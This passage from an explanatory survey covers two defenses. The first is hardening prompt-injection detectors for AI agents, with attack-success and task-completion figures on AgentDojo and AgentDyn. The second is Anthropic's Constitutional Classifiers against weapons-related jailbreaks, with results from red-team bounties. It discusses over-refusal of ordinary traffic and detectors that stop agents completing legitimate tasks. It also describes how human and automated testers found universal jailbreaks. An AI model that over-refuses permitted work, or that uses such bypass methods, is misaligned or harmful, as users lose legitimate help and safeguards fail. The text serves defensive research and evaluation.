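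Stronger hardening made the detector delete too much. When it reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0%, the agent completed over a quarter fewer tasks than with the original detector, a loss Liu and colleagues describe as modest. On AgentDyn, with rewritten text and α = 0.1, the agent completed no tasks, and 1.2% of attacks still succeeded.

The drop in completed tasks also varied by task type. With rewritten text and α = 0.05, attack success in the banking tasks fell from 5.6% to zero, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In the travel tasks, the same detector cut the share of completed tasks from 50% to 12%. The researchers therefore recommend choosing α separately for each use.

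#### Which simulated attacker trained the better detector

Training on rewritten text usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness, but the two methods gave nearly the same trade-off. At α = 0.01 they differed by less than two percentage points in every column, too little to matter given the variation between training runs. However, comparing the methods at the same α can be misleading. At α = 0.1 on AgentDojo, the agent completed 44% of its tasks with the detector trained on shifted embeddings and 25% with the one trained on rewrites.

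Liu and colleagues conclude that training on shifted embeddings also protects against real rewording, even though the shifted embeddings may not match any text. They were more surprised that simple rewriting worked as well. In the experiments on Windows programs, changes made without consulting the detector had protected much less than changes guided by it. Here the language model at least gave the detector varied, realistic examples.

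#### Comparisons that complicate the result

A defender could also make the detector stricter by lowering its threshold, which requires no simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 resulted in 7.3% attack success and 59.6% task completion, about as good as hardening with α of 0.005 or less. Hardening did better on AgentDyn, where the lower threshold reduced attack success to 6.9% but the agent completed only 18.3% of its tasks, compared with about 25% for the detectors hardened at α = 0.01. The researchers did not test thresholds below 0.25, so it is unclear whether a lower one could match the stronger forms of hardening.

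The comparison with the original detector is also flawed, because the hardened detectors received three extra passes of training. At α = 0.001 the altered data has almost no weight, yet completed tasks on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to about 27%, and attack success rose to more than 10%. The extra training or some other difference may explain much of the loss. Compared with α = 0.001, hardening at α = 0.01 looks like a better trade-off, since it cut attack success by about four points and completed tasks by only two or three.

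Protection also depended on the agent. With the language model Qwen3-235B and a detector hardened on rewrites at α = 0.01, fixed attacks succeeded 1% of the time in AgentDyn's everyday tasks, while attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 28% of the time. PIGuard, a detector from earlier work, had a similar gap on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, where fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time and adaptive ones 26.7%. Testing only with fixed attacks would have made both detectors look almost perfect.

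### Safeguards trained on synthetic variations

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, uses classifiers for a related task, checking conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Here the attacker is the user, and an attempt to get around the model's refusal to help is called a jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of both kinds. Software then paraphrases and translates the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another program generates new attacks. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this and a large set of harmless requests. This is proactive training, and the classifiers generally improved with more kinds of variation.

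The researchers tested one version on simulated attacks that used variations left out of training. Claude blocked 14% of them alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The researchers had chosen the thresholds using a larger set of attacks that included the test set, which may have inflated the block rate.

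Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an earlier prototype. They were trying to find one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice.

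The public then tested a more usable version. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. It withstood their attacks for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal, meaning it worked across the questions.

#### The successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks of the question and the answer with a classifier that reads them together. Context helps here, as it did for the agent's detector, because an answer can look harmless without its question. To reduce computation, the final version first screens each conversation with a linear score based on Claude's internal calculations, and sends only the 5.5% flagged as suspicious to a larger classifier.

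In the table, a serious bypass is a method that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Human testers' attempts | Serious bypasses | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
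| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest bypass rate, but that rate is based on a single bypass in 198,000 attempts. The earlier design's rate would produce an average of 3.7 bypasses in that many attempts, and one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final refusal rate is 87% lower than the 0.38% of 2025, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. Cost improved more clearly, since the final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

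### What an hour of testing measures

Human testers found one serious bypass of the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Hours are easier to relate to a real attacker's effort than a count of changed features. To estimate them, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods, counted those in which each participant was active, and adjusted the total to match the hours participants reported. Their 90% confidence interval for the prototype was 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that self-reports may have inflated the estimate.

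A total also combines the work of many people who may have tried the same things. The one bypass of the final version took the person who found it 30 hours. Four methods that worked on all eight questions against the earlier design took an average of 27 hours each.

An attacker's skill and tools also matter. No participant in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the public test had an easier task than a criminal would. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them or investigated suspicious accounts.

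Hours of human testing are an even poorer guide to how a defense will hold up against automated attacks. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's own tests, reports that an automated tester found more serious jailbreaks than people had in 23 of 24 comparisons on biological safeguards, and cut the time for some discoveries from weeks to hours.
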